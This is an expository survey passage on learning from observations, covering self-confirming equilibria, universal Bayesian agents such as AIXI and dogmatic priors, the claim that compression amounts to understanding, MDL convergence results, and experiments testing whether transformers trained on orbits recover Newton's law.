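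Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, gave this kind of situation its name. In a self-confirming equilibrium, every player responds optimally to its own beliefs, which are correct along the path of play but may be wrong elsewhere. A Nash equilibrium requires them to be correct elsewhere too. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to one of the original theorems about when the two concepts lead to the same outcomes, and proved a replacement.

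Miller and Sanchirico extend their objection about the choice of a list to Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth. Choosing a list that includes what everyone will do is particularly hard in a game, because a player's best response to the strategies on the list may not be on it. For example, each shop considers only two strategies for the other, neither of which ever cuts the price first. If the shops were less patient, both would cut in the first week, which each had considered impossible for the other. Miller and Sanchirico therefore doubt that players will learn even the path of play. Self-confirming equilibrium shows how much players can still get wrong after they learn it.

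### Superstitions in policy and in the laboratory

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call false beliefs "superstitions" and look for examples in economic policy. In one example, a government chooses between high and low redistribution, and a citizen then decides whether to invest. The citizen would invest under low redistribution and get 2 on average, but doesn't invest under high redistribution and gets 1. The government's payoff is the citizen's payoff, plus 0.5 for fairness if redistribution is high.

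Low redistribution would therefore be worth 2 to the government, and high redistribution 1.5. But the government believes that the citizen wouldn't invest under either policy, which would make low redistribution worth only 1. So it chooses high redistribution, correctly predicts that the citizen won't invest, and never finds out that the citizen would have invested under low redistribution.

Fudenberg and Levine contrast this with the error that the economist Robert Lucas warned about. A ruler takes one of a peasant's four units of corn in peacetime and all four in wartime. An adviser sees that revenue is higher when the tax is high and recommends the high tax at all times. The peasant then stops planting, and revenue falls to zero. The adviser's statistics described the old policy accurately but led to a wrong prediction about the new one. The next harvest exposes this error.

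Knowledge of the other side's incentives can replace an experiment. A government that knew the citizen's payoffs could work out that low redistribution would lead to investment. It could not learn those payoffs from its record of past investment, because that record is the same whether or not the superstition is true.

Experiments provide some evidence that people make such mistakes. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Fudenberg and Levine distinguish losses that players could recognise from their own experience from losses they could discover only by trying something else. Proposers' losses of the second kind were three to five times as large as the losses that responders knowingly accepted by rejecting offers. Subjects typically play only about ten rounds, and learning how often people reject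 a given offer takes several trials, so experimenting may not have been worth it.

Patience doesn't remove all superstitions, even when tests are safe. Patient players experiment enough to learn what follows a single departure from the usual path, but they rarely reach situations two or more departures away. Fudenberg and Levine report that false beliefs about those situations can persist however patient the players are.

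### Universal agents and the dogmatic prior

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to an agent called AIXI. AIXI uses a universal mixture $\xi$ over environments, each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's observations given its actions. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under $\xi$, giving later rewards less weight.

The convergence guarantee for such agents concerns the policy they follow. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, writes $V_\mu^\pi$ for the value of a policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$, meaning its expected discounted future reward on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\mu$ has positive weight in the mixture and the agent follows $\pi$, then with probability 1

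$$V_\xi^\pi(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t) \to 0,$$

where $h_t$ is the history of actions and observations up to time $t$. Once $\pi$ is fixed, this history is an ordinary observed sequence, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. The values converge too, because two expectations of a quantity between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than the largest gap between the underlying probabilities. Hutter had earlier proved a weaker version, in which the difference converges only on average.

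The same policy $\pi$ appears in both terms. Leike points out that another policy might have a higher true value but a lower value under the mixture. The agent may then never follow that policy and so never discover the error. The agent that always takes A satisfies the guarantee because it is right about A's value.

One might hope that a far-sighted agent with a universal prior would explore enough to avoid this. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that it need not. They take any computable policy $\pi$ and construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ gives it zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. They then define a new mixture,

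$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi,$$

with a small positive $\varepsilon$. (The weights may add up to less than 1, as in Solomonoff's predictor.) This is still a universal mixture, because it gives every environment on the original list some weight.

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees, so the posterior weight of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is about 99% sure that any departure leads to hell. It values a departure at no more than $0.01/1.01 \approx 0.0099$, so it will follow $\pi$ as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 that way. Leike and Hutter call $\xi'$ a dogmatic prior. For example, an agent rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly might have a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets only every third bit right. It would keep following that policy, although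 it could get half the bits right by guessing at random.

Such a prior is contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that the universal computer behind it should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring the computer to have a short description wouldn't exclude it either, because describing it takes only slightly more bits than describing the original computer, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$. In some settings, a Bayesian agent does learn to act optimally whatever its prior. For example, it does so in a class of environments where it can always return to any earlier situation, provided that it looks further and further ahead as time passes.

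### What exploration costs

A designer can also make the agent explore, for example by requiring it to try option B in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This gives 20 trials in the first million rounds. If world 2 is real, these trials reduce the agent's total payoff by 8 on average. If world 1 is real, B will typically pay in about 18 of them, which multiplies the odds for world 1 by $9^{16}$, or nearly two quadrillion.

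Thompson sampling is less mechanical. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its posterior weights, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. In the example, the agent draws world 1 with probability 0.3 the first time, so it soon tries B. An agent with a dogmatic prior and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would draw something other than $\nu$ about once in a hundred draws. If it then departed from $\pi$ and received any reward, it would know that $\nu$ was false.

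Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that if an agent uses Thompson sampling over any countable list of environments that includes the true one, the expected difference between the best achievable value and the value of its own policy tends to zero. The agent doesn't have to identify the true environment, and generally won't. Its posterior concentrates on environments that it can't distinguish from the true one.

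Thompson sampling still tests only policies that are optimal under some hypothesis, so the agent may remain wrong about other policies. Leike describes knowledge-seeking agents, which ignore reward and choose actions for the information they expect to gain. These agents do learn the value of actions they don't take.

Exploration can lose an agent a lot of reward. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.99, and exactly one of 100 others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. An agent that uses Thompson sampling and draws a new hypothesis every round will try about 50 worthless options before it finds the best one. An agent that always takes 0.99 would take about 5,000 rounds to fall as far behind an agent that chose the best option from the start.

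The loss can also be permanent. If one of the shops had a rival that really would retaliate, a single price cut would earn it 2 extra in the first week and lose it 2 in every week after that. The optimality result doesn't count this as a failure because, as Leike and colleagues point out, once an agent has fallen into a trap, all its actions are equally bad and therefore equally optimal. An agent that is certain to become optimal in this sense even has to explore every trap, in case there is "hidden treasure" inside. Leike and colleagues show that the agent's average loss per round tends to zero, but only by assuming, among other things, that it can recover from its mistakes.

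Leike and Hutter similarly object that BayesExp, an agent that alternates between seeking reward and exploring, has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The fearful agent and the reckless one can have the same data, and whether a test is worth the risk depends on how much probability the prior gives to disaster.

Small trials may not show what a larger reform would do. In another example from Fudenberg and Levine, two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. If one country stops, investors move to the other, and the first country gets nothing. An international agency concludes that abolishing monopolies is disastrous. But if both countries abolished them, investors would stay in both and total welfare would rise from 3 to 4 per country. Repeating the one-country trial would make the agency more confident in its wrong conclusion about a joint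 reform.

### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment, which causes trouble when the environment contains other agents like it. Its list contains only computable environments, and AIXI isn't computable, so two AIXI agents are not on each other's lists. This is a version of Miller and Sanchirico's objection that best responses can fall outside the list.

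Leike solves the problem for idealised agents with a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. The oracle may answer at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. Leike uses it to construct a large class of policies that includes the agents' own best responses, so their beliefs can contain a grain of truth. Agents that use Thompson sampling over this class converge to approximate Nash equilibria.

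In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) go further and make the agent part of what it predicts. Each of its hypotheses is a "universe" that assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions as well as to its observations. The agent can then treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that plays against an exact copy of itself can expect the copy to make the same choice, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

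Meulemans and colleagues prove that if such agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their predictions converge to the truth and their play approaches what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is approximately optimal under its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions relate to other agents' actions. They also use reflective oracles to construct agents that have a grain of truth and consider every computable universe.

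They also define a stricter equilibrium, based on how similar the agents really are, but the convergence theorem does not guarantee that agents reach it. Suppose an agent always cooperates with its copy and assigns a probability of 0.001 to defecting itself in the next round. Its beliefs about what the copy would do if the agent defected can change the probability it assigns to any combination of their moves by at most 0.001. So its forecasts can be almost perfect even if it is wrongly certain that the copy would cooperate if the agent defected.

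## Choosing the shortest description: the claim that compression is understanding

Solomonoff's predictor averages over every computable hypothesis, whereas scientists usually settle on one and tend to prefer the one that explains the most in the fewest words. Several AI researchers have turned this preference into an argument that a good enough predictor must understand the world. They say that prediction amounts to compression, and that compressing data as far as possible requires finding the mechanism that produced them.

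### The argument in its proponents' words

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin summed up the idea in the slogan "comprehension is compression". *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) traces it through information theory and machine learning to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023.

Language models learn to predict the next token of a text, which is a word or piece of a word. In a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that doing this well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that the statistics of text come from people, so a model that compresses them has to work out the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind what people do. In a talk that August, which Queloz and Beckmann quote, he said that if you compress data really well, "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it".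 He also gives the example of a detective story, where a model needs some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in the plot to predict the culprit's name.

*On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, a transcript of the August talk, contains a more careful version of the claim. Sutskever imagines joining two large files and compressing the result. A good compressor uses patterns in one file to shorten the other, and the saving measures the structure they share. The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that prints the data, whose length is the Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can find this program in general, but Sutskever regards training a large neural network as approximating the ideal compressor by searching over small programs. He used the argument to explain why training on unlabelled data helps with other tasks, and admitted that it still needed a lot of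 hand-waving.

Marcus Hutter has funded a prize based on this idea since 2006. Contestants for the Hutter Prize (*500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*) compress a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia, and the size of the program that unpacks the file counts towards the total. The September 2024 record is about 110.8 million bytes, roughly a ninth of the original size. Hutter reasons that the ultimate compressor of Wikipedia should "understand" all human knowledge.

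Hutter supports this in the contest's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, with a passage about markup languages from which he removed 12 words. Someone who knows no English can recover a few of them by matching patterns. An English speaker can recover more, including the word "two", which requires counting the items that follow, and an expert on markup languages can fill in the rest. The more a reader understands, the more text one can delete without losing anything. He concludes that a program that reconstructs text as well as a human should count as having the same understanding.

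Newer versions of the claim vary in strength. Zhang and Liu's *A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2025) includes the line "to understand is to compress", while *Atomic Units of X* (2026) only links compression to finding regularities that support prediction and generalisation.

The strong version is true only if good forecasts give short codes, the shortest code for the data contains the mechanism that produced them, and containing the mechanism amounts to understanding.

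### Good forecasts give short codes

A code represents each possible message $x$ by a string of bits, called its codeword. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the lengths $\ell(x)$ must satisfy Kraft's inequality, $\sum_x 2^{-\ell(x)} \leq 1$, so short codewords for some messages force others to have long ones. Any probability distribution $Q$ gives a code with lengths of about $-\log_2 Q(x)$. A message with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10.

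The probability of a sequence is the product of the forecasts for its symbols, so its code length is a sum:

$$L(x_{1:n}) = -\log_2 \xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 \xi(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}).$$

Each term is the log loss of one forecast, the penalty that language models minimise in training. Arithmetic coding produces a file whose length almost exactly equals the sum of these terms.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8. A code based on a forecast of 0.8 uses 0.32 bits for each head and 2.32 bits for each tail, or about 722 bits on average for 1,000 tosses. A code based on a forecast of 0.65 uses about 800 bits, and one based on 0.5 uses 1,000. The excess over 722 is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the forecasts, in bits. Solomonoff's bound therefore also limits file sizes. On average, the universal mixture's code is at most $K(\mu)$ bits longer than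 a code based on the true distribution $\mu$.

Conversely, we can turn a compressor into a forecaster by giving each possible next symbol a higher probability the less it lengthens the compressed file. Queloz and Beckmann describe how Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used a standard file compressor this way to generate new data, but the results were noisy.

The receiver needs the same forecasts as the sender to decode the file. The sender can include a description of the model $M$ along with the data $D$, which takes $L(M) + L(D \mid M)$ bits in total. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use an alternative that avoids sending the model. Alice wants to send Bob the labels for a set of images they both have. They start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure. Alice encodes the first batch of labels with her network's forecasts,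 Bob decodes it, and both train their networks on it before she encodes the next. At the end, Bob has all the labels and an exact copy of Alice's trained network.

This method takes more bits than encoding all the labels with the finished network would. Yang and colleagues prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected excess is an upper bound on the description length of what the network has learned. They also derive a bound on the network's errors on unseen examples. On two standard image datasets, the excess correlated with the gap between training and test performance at above 0.9. This is a rigorous argument related to Sutskever's, but it concerns performance on new data of the same kind, not mechanisms.

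Good forecasts give short codes, but the length of the encoded data depends only on the probabilities assigned to the observed sequence. Observationally equivalent hypotheses assign the same probabilities, so they compress the data equally well. A million bits from the sealed box take a million bits to store, whether the learner thinks the box contains one coin or two. One hypothesis can give a shorter total description than the other only if the hypothesis itself is shorter.

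### What minimum description length guarantees

The principle of minimum description length, or MDL, tells a learner to choose the hypothesis for which the total is smallest:

$$\nu^*(x) = \arg\min_\nu \big\{ K(\nu) - \log_2 \nu(x) \big\}.$$

With prior weights of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, this is also the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, the correct hypothesis saves about 0.28 bits per toss compared with the fair-coin hypothesis. If it takes 10 more bits to describe, the combined description of hypothesis and data becomes shorter after about 36 tosses. A hypothesis that lists the data saves nothing, because its description is as long as the data. Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats memorisation as the limiting case of no real compression.

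Hutter proves the counterpart of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem for this method in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009). If the list of hypotheses is countable and includes the truth, then with probability 1 the forecasts of the chosen hypothesis merge with the true ones, for all future events at once. Each observation can depend on earlier ones in any way, and the hypotheses need not be identifiable.

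The proof compares each rival $\nu$ with the truth $\mu$ through the ratio $\nu(x)/\mu(x)$. If the ratio tends to zero, the rival's total length exceeds the truth's by an ever larger margin, and the learner eventually stops choosing it. If the ratio tends to a positive limit, Hutter shows that the rival's forecasts merge with the true ones on that sequence. Every hypothesis that isn't eliminated therefore forecasts well, but the proof doesn't require it to be true. With infinitely many hypotheses, Hutter also has to show that the learner won't keep switching to ever more complicated ones.

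The learner may not even settle on a hypothesis. Hutter describes a coin with a fixed bias and a rival hypothesis under which the bias wobbles around the true value by smaller and smaller amounts. With suitable wobbles, the hypothesis with the shorter total description keeps changing, so the learner switches between the two forever. Its forecasts still converge, because the two hypotheses agree more and more closely about the next toss. For such cases, Hutter advises giving up on identifying the model and measuring only predictive success.

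When data are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, minimum description length (MDL) eventually selects the true distribution from a countable list, and a Bayesian posterior concentrates on it too. But several mechanisms may produce that distribution.

Choosing a single hypothesis can also lead to large errors before the forecasts converge. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2004) gives an error bound for MDL that is exponentially larger than the bound for a mixture. If the truth takes 10 bits to describe, the mixture's total squared error is at most about 7, while the bound for MDL is about 21,500. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (2005) reports that MDL's actual error can also be exponentially larger, even when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias, so the gap is not just a weakness of the proof.

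### When one program has to explain everything

MDL describes the data in two parts and puts the random details in the second. Sutskever's ideal compressor instead looks for a single program that prints all the data, including the noise. *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) studies forecasts based on such one-part codes. A possible next symbol gets a high forecast if the shortest program for the data plus that symbol is hardly longer than the one for the data alone.

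If the sequence has no randomness, the forecast for the symbol that actually comes next soon reaches 1. The forecasts for the other symbols can stay wrong for much longer. Hutter constructs a universal computer on which one 64-bit program prints zeros forever, while many other 64-bit programs print some number of zeros and then a 1, each with a different number. Suppose the data are all zeros. At every step, one of those other programs is about to print a 1, and it is exactly as short as the program for endless zeros. The method therefore gives both symbols a forecast of 1, and it goes on doing so for $2^{64} - 2$ steps, or about 18 quintillion. Solomonoff's mixture does far better on the same computer, because it counts all the programs that will print another zero, and until near the end these vastly outnumber the single program that won't. (A 1 here is just a symbol that might have come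 next, so this is a failure to forecast and has nothing to do with what-if questions.)

With random data, forecasts from the single shortest program can be poor and may never converge, even though Solomonoff's sum over all programs forecasts extremely well. Program lengths are whole numbers, so the shortest program's forecasts can only be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Rescaling the forecasts for heads and tails to add up to 1 allows values such as 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, but for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, the closest available value is 2/3, however many tosses the learner has seen. Forecasts from standard Kolmogorov complexity, which requires the program to halt, are even worse, and Hutter describes them as failing completely.

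### Descriptions that are almost the shortest

In practice, nobody finds the shortest description. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, ask how close a learner has to get. Their learner scores each hypothesis by $\lambda K(\nu) - \log_2 \nu(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets how heavily complexity counts, and may choose any hypothesis whose score is within $C$ bits of the best. Their main theorem is that for every $\lambda \geq 1$ and every fixed $C$, the forecasts $\rho_t$ have a finite total error:

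$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \big(\mu(a \mid x_{1:t-1}) - \rho_t(a \mid x_{1:t-1})\big)^2\right] \leq \frac{336\,\lambda\, 2^{C/\lambda}}{w_\mu}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, each additional bit of slack doubles the bound, and Li and colleagues show that errors can grow at about this rate.

If $\lambda$ is less than 1, the criterion penalizes complexity too little. A learner that meets it can then write the observed data into its hypothesis, and its total error can be infinite. The contest's questions and answers make a similar point about halving the penalty, and add that doubling it would make Solomonoff's universal distribution the best choice. That distribution predicts very well, but it is a mixture of all computable mechanisms and doesn't single one out.

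The guarantee also fails if the slack is a percentage of the total, however small, because the number of bits it allows grows with the data. For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, a forecast of 0.65 makes the code about 11% longer, so a learner with a slack of 12% could keep that forecast forever.

All these results concern forecast errors. Identifying the mechanism requires more precision, because a learner within 12 bits of the shortest description could still use either of two mechanisms whose descriptions differ by 12 bits. Real compressors are much further from the optimum. When Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the 2024 record for the Wikipedia extract, they beat the previous one by about 14 million bits, so the earlier program could have lacked many mechanisms that each take a few thousand bits to describe. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever himself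 said that the models of the time "generalize dramatically worse than people".

### The coin that costs 12 bits

Even the exact shortest description can leave out part of the mechanism. Suppose the sealed box really contains two fair coins and prints 1 when they match. Describing the one-coin box takes 40 bits, and describing the two-coin box takes 52.

| Bits printed so far | Total length, one coin | Total length, two coins | Odds for one coin |
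|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 52 | 4,096 to 1 |
| 100 | 140 | 152 | 4,096 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,040 | 1,000,052 | 4,096 to 1 |

The 12-bit gap never closes, so a learner with a simplicity prior always assigns odds of $2^{12}$, or 4,096 to 1, against the true hypothesis, even though it forecasts every bit perfectly. If someone glues the first coin to heads, the correct probability of a 1 is 0.5. This learner's mixture gives about 0.9999, and an MDL learner, which uses only the one-coin hypothesis, gives a probability of 1.

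If both coins landed heads with probability 0.6, then after about 10,000 printed bits the learner would have reason to use a better description that is 12 bits longer. But a single coin with a bias of 0.52 would produce data with the same distribution, so the learner would still have no evidence for a second coin.

Minimising length removes any cause that leaves no trace of its own in the data. This is usually a good policy, since one can invent any number of undetectable causes and hardly any exist. If boxes occurred in the proportions the prior assumes, the learner would be wrong about only one box in 4,097. But this confidence comes from the prior, not the printed bits, and the shortest code for those bits omits the true mechanism.

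### What varied data can reveal

Defenders of the compression argument can reply that real data are much more varied than the output of one sealed box. The internet contains laboratory reports, repair manuals and accounts of accidents, so it records the results of many interventions. If the data include a run in which somebody glued the first coin and the box still printed a 0, the one-coin hypothesis gives that run probability zero, and no code based on it can represent the data. As the data become more varied, fewer mechanisms fit all of them. This is a good reason to expect language models to answer many questions about interventions correctly when the data record the same intervention or a similar one. It is a weaker reason to trust their answers about an untried drug.

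Causes that affect many things at once can also support the argument. A cause that takes 12 bits to describe may save fewer bits than that in one file but thousands across a whole library. Kepler's laws compress the positions of the planets, but Newton's also cover moons, comets, tides and falling objects. Queloz and Beckmann point out that a description of all these data together is shorter with Newton's laws, so compression favours the deeper theory.

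Suppose that one coin in the box switches a red lamp, the other switches a green lamp, and the printer prints 1 when both lamps are on or both are off. Somebody records the red lamp, the green lamp and the printed bits. Each record looks like the tosses of a fair coin, and any two are independent, so compressing two together saves nothing. But any two of the records determine the third, so compressing all three together saves one bit per second. If the pattern takes 12 bits to describe, the savings equal the length of the description after 12 seconds. A good compressor would find this kind of shared structure, which Sutskever describes.

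The pattern doesn't show what causes what, however. The red lamp is on exactly when the printed bit matches the green lamp, counting "on" as 1. So the same data fit a mechanism in which the green lamp and the printed bits are random and a circuit turns on the red lamp when they match. If somebody forces the red lamp to stay on in the real box, the printed bit will match the green lamp every time. In the alternative mechanism, forcing the red lamp changes nothing else, so the printed bit will match the green lamp only half the time. The two descriptions are about equally long, so compressing the records gives no way to choose between them.

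Sometimes the causal direction does affect the length. Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, consider data on health and sleep from different countries. Suppose the share of healthy people varies among 50 countries, but health affects sleep in the same way everywhere. If each variable is either good or bad, a model in which health causes sleep needs one number per country plus two shared numbers, or 52. A model in which sleep causes health generally needs three numbers per country, or 150. At 10 bits per number, the lengths are 520 and 1,500 bits, and the difference grows with each added country.

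Liang and colleagues prove results of this kind for a restricted class of computers, on which the shortest descriptions favour causal models and the fewest changes between environments. On a universal computer, the advantage could be much smaller. A program for the reverse direction could store the same 52 numbers, use Bayes' rule to calculate the other 150, then generate sleep first and health second. The conversion would need only a fixed set of instructions, so the difference would stop growing.

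They acknowledge that if nobody knows which interventions created the differences between environments, the data remain correlational and don't identify the true causal graph. They therefore define a weaker notion, "algorithmic causality", which is a property of the program that compression selects. They ask how else to explain the reliable causal knowledge of people and animals, given that identification normally requires unrealistic assumptions. It's a fair question, although part of the answer must be that people and animals experiment.

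Liang and colleagues also explain why a low log loss may not be enough to produce such structure. Two networks can give identical outputs even though one stores a mechanism once and reuses it in every context, while the other is a single complicated network. Their log losses are equal, and they differ only in program length. Training a language model to predict text minimises the log loss, so the preference for reusable mechanisms must come from elsewhere, such as the network's design or the way it learns.

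A more philosophical reply is that a difference no data could show may not matter. If nothing anyone did could reveal the second coin, it would be hard to say what a learner loses by leaving it out. But anyone who can open the box and glue a coin can reveal it. Some differences also matter to people even when the usual kinds of experiment would not show them. A treatment that does nothing gives the same results in every randomised trial as one that helps half the patients and harms the other half, but only the second could have caused a patient's death.

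### Kepler and the stenographer

Philosophers disagree about whether a learner would have understanding even if its short description did contain the mechanism. Daniel Wilkenfeld argued in 2018 that understanding is a kind of compression, in that people understand something to the extent that they can generate useful information about it from a shorter description. Most other philosophers have described understanding as grasping how things are connected and being able to explain them and handle new or counterfactual cases.

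Queloz and Beckmann try to unite these views. They begin with Kepler, who condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's astronomical records into three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed the records by writing them in shorthand, but only Kepler's laws help anyone understand the planets.

For Queloz and Beckmann, understanding a subject means having a mental model of its structure that lets one predict and compress data about it. Compression is a by-product of understanding, or in their words its "representational shadow". They think human understanding often takes the form of a few simple principles because people have to remember and use their models, show others that they can be trusted, and teach what they know, and simple principles make all of this easier. A system that only has to predict accurately is under less pressure to be simple. They expect such systems to develop "opaque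 understanding", which is accurate but too complicated for anyone to explain.

An obvious objection is that a program can create a .zip file without understanding the text in it. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the program does exploit real patterns, but only in the repetition of letters and strings. They conclude that compression is "promiscuous", since people or programs can compress the same data by grasping very different structures, so compression alone doesn't determine what someone has understood. They thereby concede the main point against Sutskever's argument, though they still think that compression always reflects sensitivity to some structure.

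Shorter rules don't always make a subject easier to understand. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" in terms of a single operation, written $\uparrow$, which means "not both". "A or B" becomes $(A \uparrow A) \uparrow (B \uparrow B)$. This shortens the list of basic operations but lengthens almost every statement written with them. Queloz and Beckmann call it a false economy for everyday reasoning, but an advance for someone who studies logic itself.

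The sealed box is harder for Queloz and Beckmann's account than the stenographer, because the one-coin hypothesis is about the box itself, while the stenographer captures the structure of the notation instead of the planets. They measure the depth of understanding by how compressed a model is, how accurate it is, and how wide a range of data it covers. Judged by the printed bits alone, the false one-coin model counts as deeper than the two-coin model, because it is shorter and equally accurate. The two-coin model counts as deeper only if the range includes what happens after somebody glues a coin. They do list the ability to answer what-if questions among the signs of understanding, and the one-coin learner would fail that test.

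Freeborn's position that compression is necessary but not sufficient for systematic understanding seems the most defensible. Queloz and Beckmann similarly argue that we can't tell from a language model's predictive success alone whether it has captured the reality that texts describe, the grammar of the language, or only shallow relations among words.

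## Neural networks trained on orbits and taxi routes

Researchers cannot easily tell from a language model's forecasts of text what it has learned about the world, partly because nobody can write down the mechanism that produces text. So they also train networks on data from simple worlds, such as planetary orbits or taxi routes, where they know the mechanism exactly. They can then look for that mechanism inside the network, or test the network on tasks absent from the training data.

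### Networks are not ideal Bayesian learners

Most of these networks are transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. A transformer converts the sequence so far into lists of numbers called activations, passes them through a series of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next symbol. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the log loss.

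Unlike a Bayesian learner, a trained network has a single set of parameters rather than a weighted list of hypotheses. Its design and training make some solutions easier to reach than others, which works somewhat like a prior, but nobody can check whether this "prior" gives the true distribution any weight. Training can also end at parameters far from the best ones.

The convergence theorems therefore do not apply to these networks, and experiments on them can neither confirm nor refute the theorems. An ideal Bayesian learner might find a mechanism that a network misses in the same data, and a network that does find it may do so because of its design. But the experiments can show whether the kinds of systems people build recover the mechanism when they forecast accurately.

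### Accurate orbits and five wrong laws

Kepler could predict where the planets would be, and Newton later explained their orbits with the force of gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer that can predict orbits has also found Newton's law of gravitation.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so every position became two symbols, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion symbols. Its forecasts for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

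According to Newton, the force between a sun of mass $m_1$ and a planet of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$. To look for this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network, training it further to output the strength of the force at each point of an orbit. They trained it on 9,000 simulated systems and on two known forces from each of 1,000 others, then collected its predictions for the remaining forces in those 1,000 systems. They then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fits the predictions.

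They repeated the last step on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas, all wrong. Two of them were

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

The first does not depend on distance. As a control, they gave a nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

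However, the control had an advantage because it received the planet's mass directly, while the network could infer the mass only from the known forces. In these simulations, a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. A planet a thousand times heavier than another can follow practically the same path around the same sun, although the force on it is a thousand times greater. The recorded positions therefore contain almost no information about the planet's mass, much as the printed bits contain no information about the coins in the sealed box.

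Vafa and colleagues also tried pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements do reveal both masses. The resulting formula, $F \propto m_1/e^r$, was still wrong, so missing information about the masses can't be the whole explanation.

A broader test supported the same conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets, each containing a simple function of the masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state. Three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, mostly did poorly on a related task. They had to fill in 440 missing forces from ten known ones without being told that the numbers were forces.

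### Networks that do encode the force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to the bins. When training starts, the network has no information about which bins are neighbours. Even after training, a weighted sum of the numbers representing a bin matched the bin's true coordinate only roughly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.86.

Each bin is about 0.0143 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Gravity puts the Earth's next weekly position about 0.0145 units, or roughly one bin, away from a straight-line extrapolation of its last two. For Neptune the difference is about a thousandth of a bin, so nobody could estimate the force from a few weekly positions, and a network has to use a much longer stretch of the orbit.

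Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network coordinates as continuous numbers, and they added noise to past positions during training so that it would learn to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Their simulated systems had a single planet and a sun of fixed mass. After training, they fitted linear probes, which estimate a quantity such as the force as a weighted sum of the network's activations.

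| Past positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

In Newton's mechanics, two recent positions are enough to predict a planet's next one, because they give its current position and velocity. A network given only two positions encodes the force almost perfectly. A network given 100 can instead fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done. This method gives better long-range forecasts, because fitting many points reduces the effect of noise. Anyone who chose between the two networks by forecast accuracy would therefore pick the one that encodes the force less precisely.

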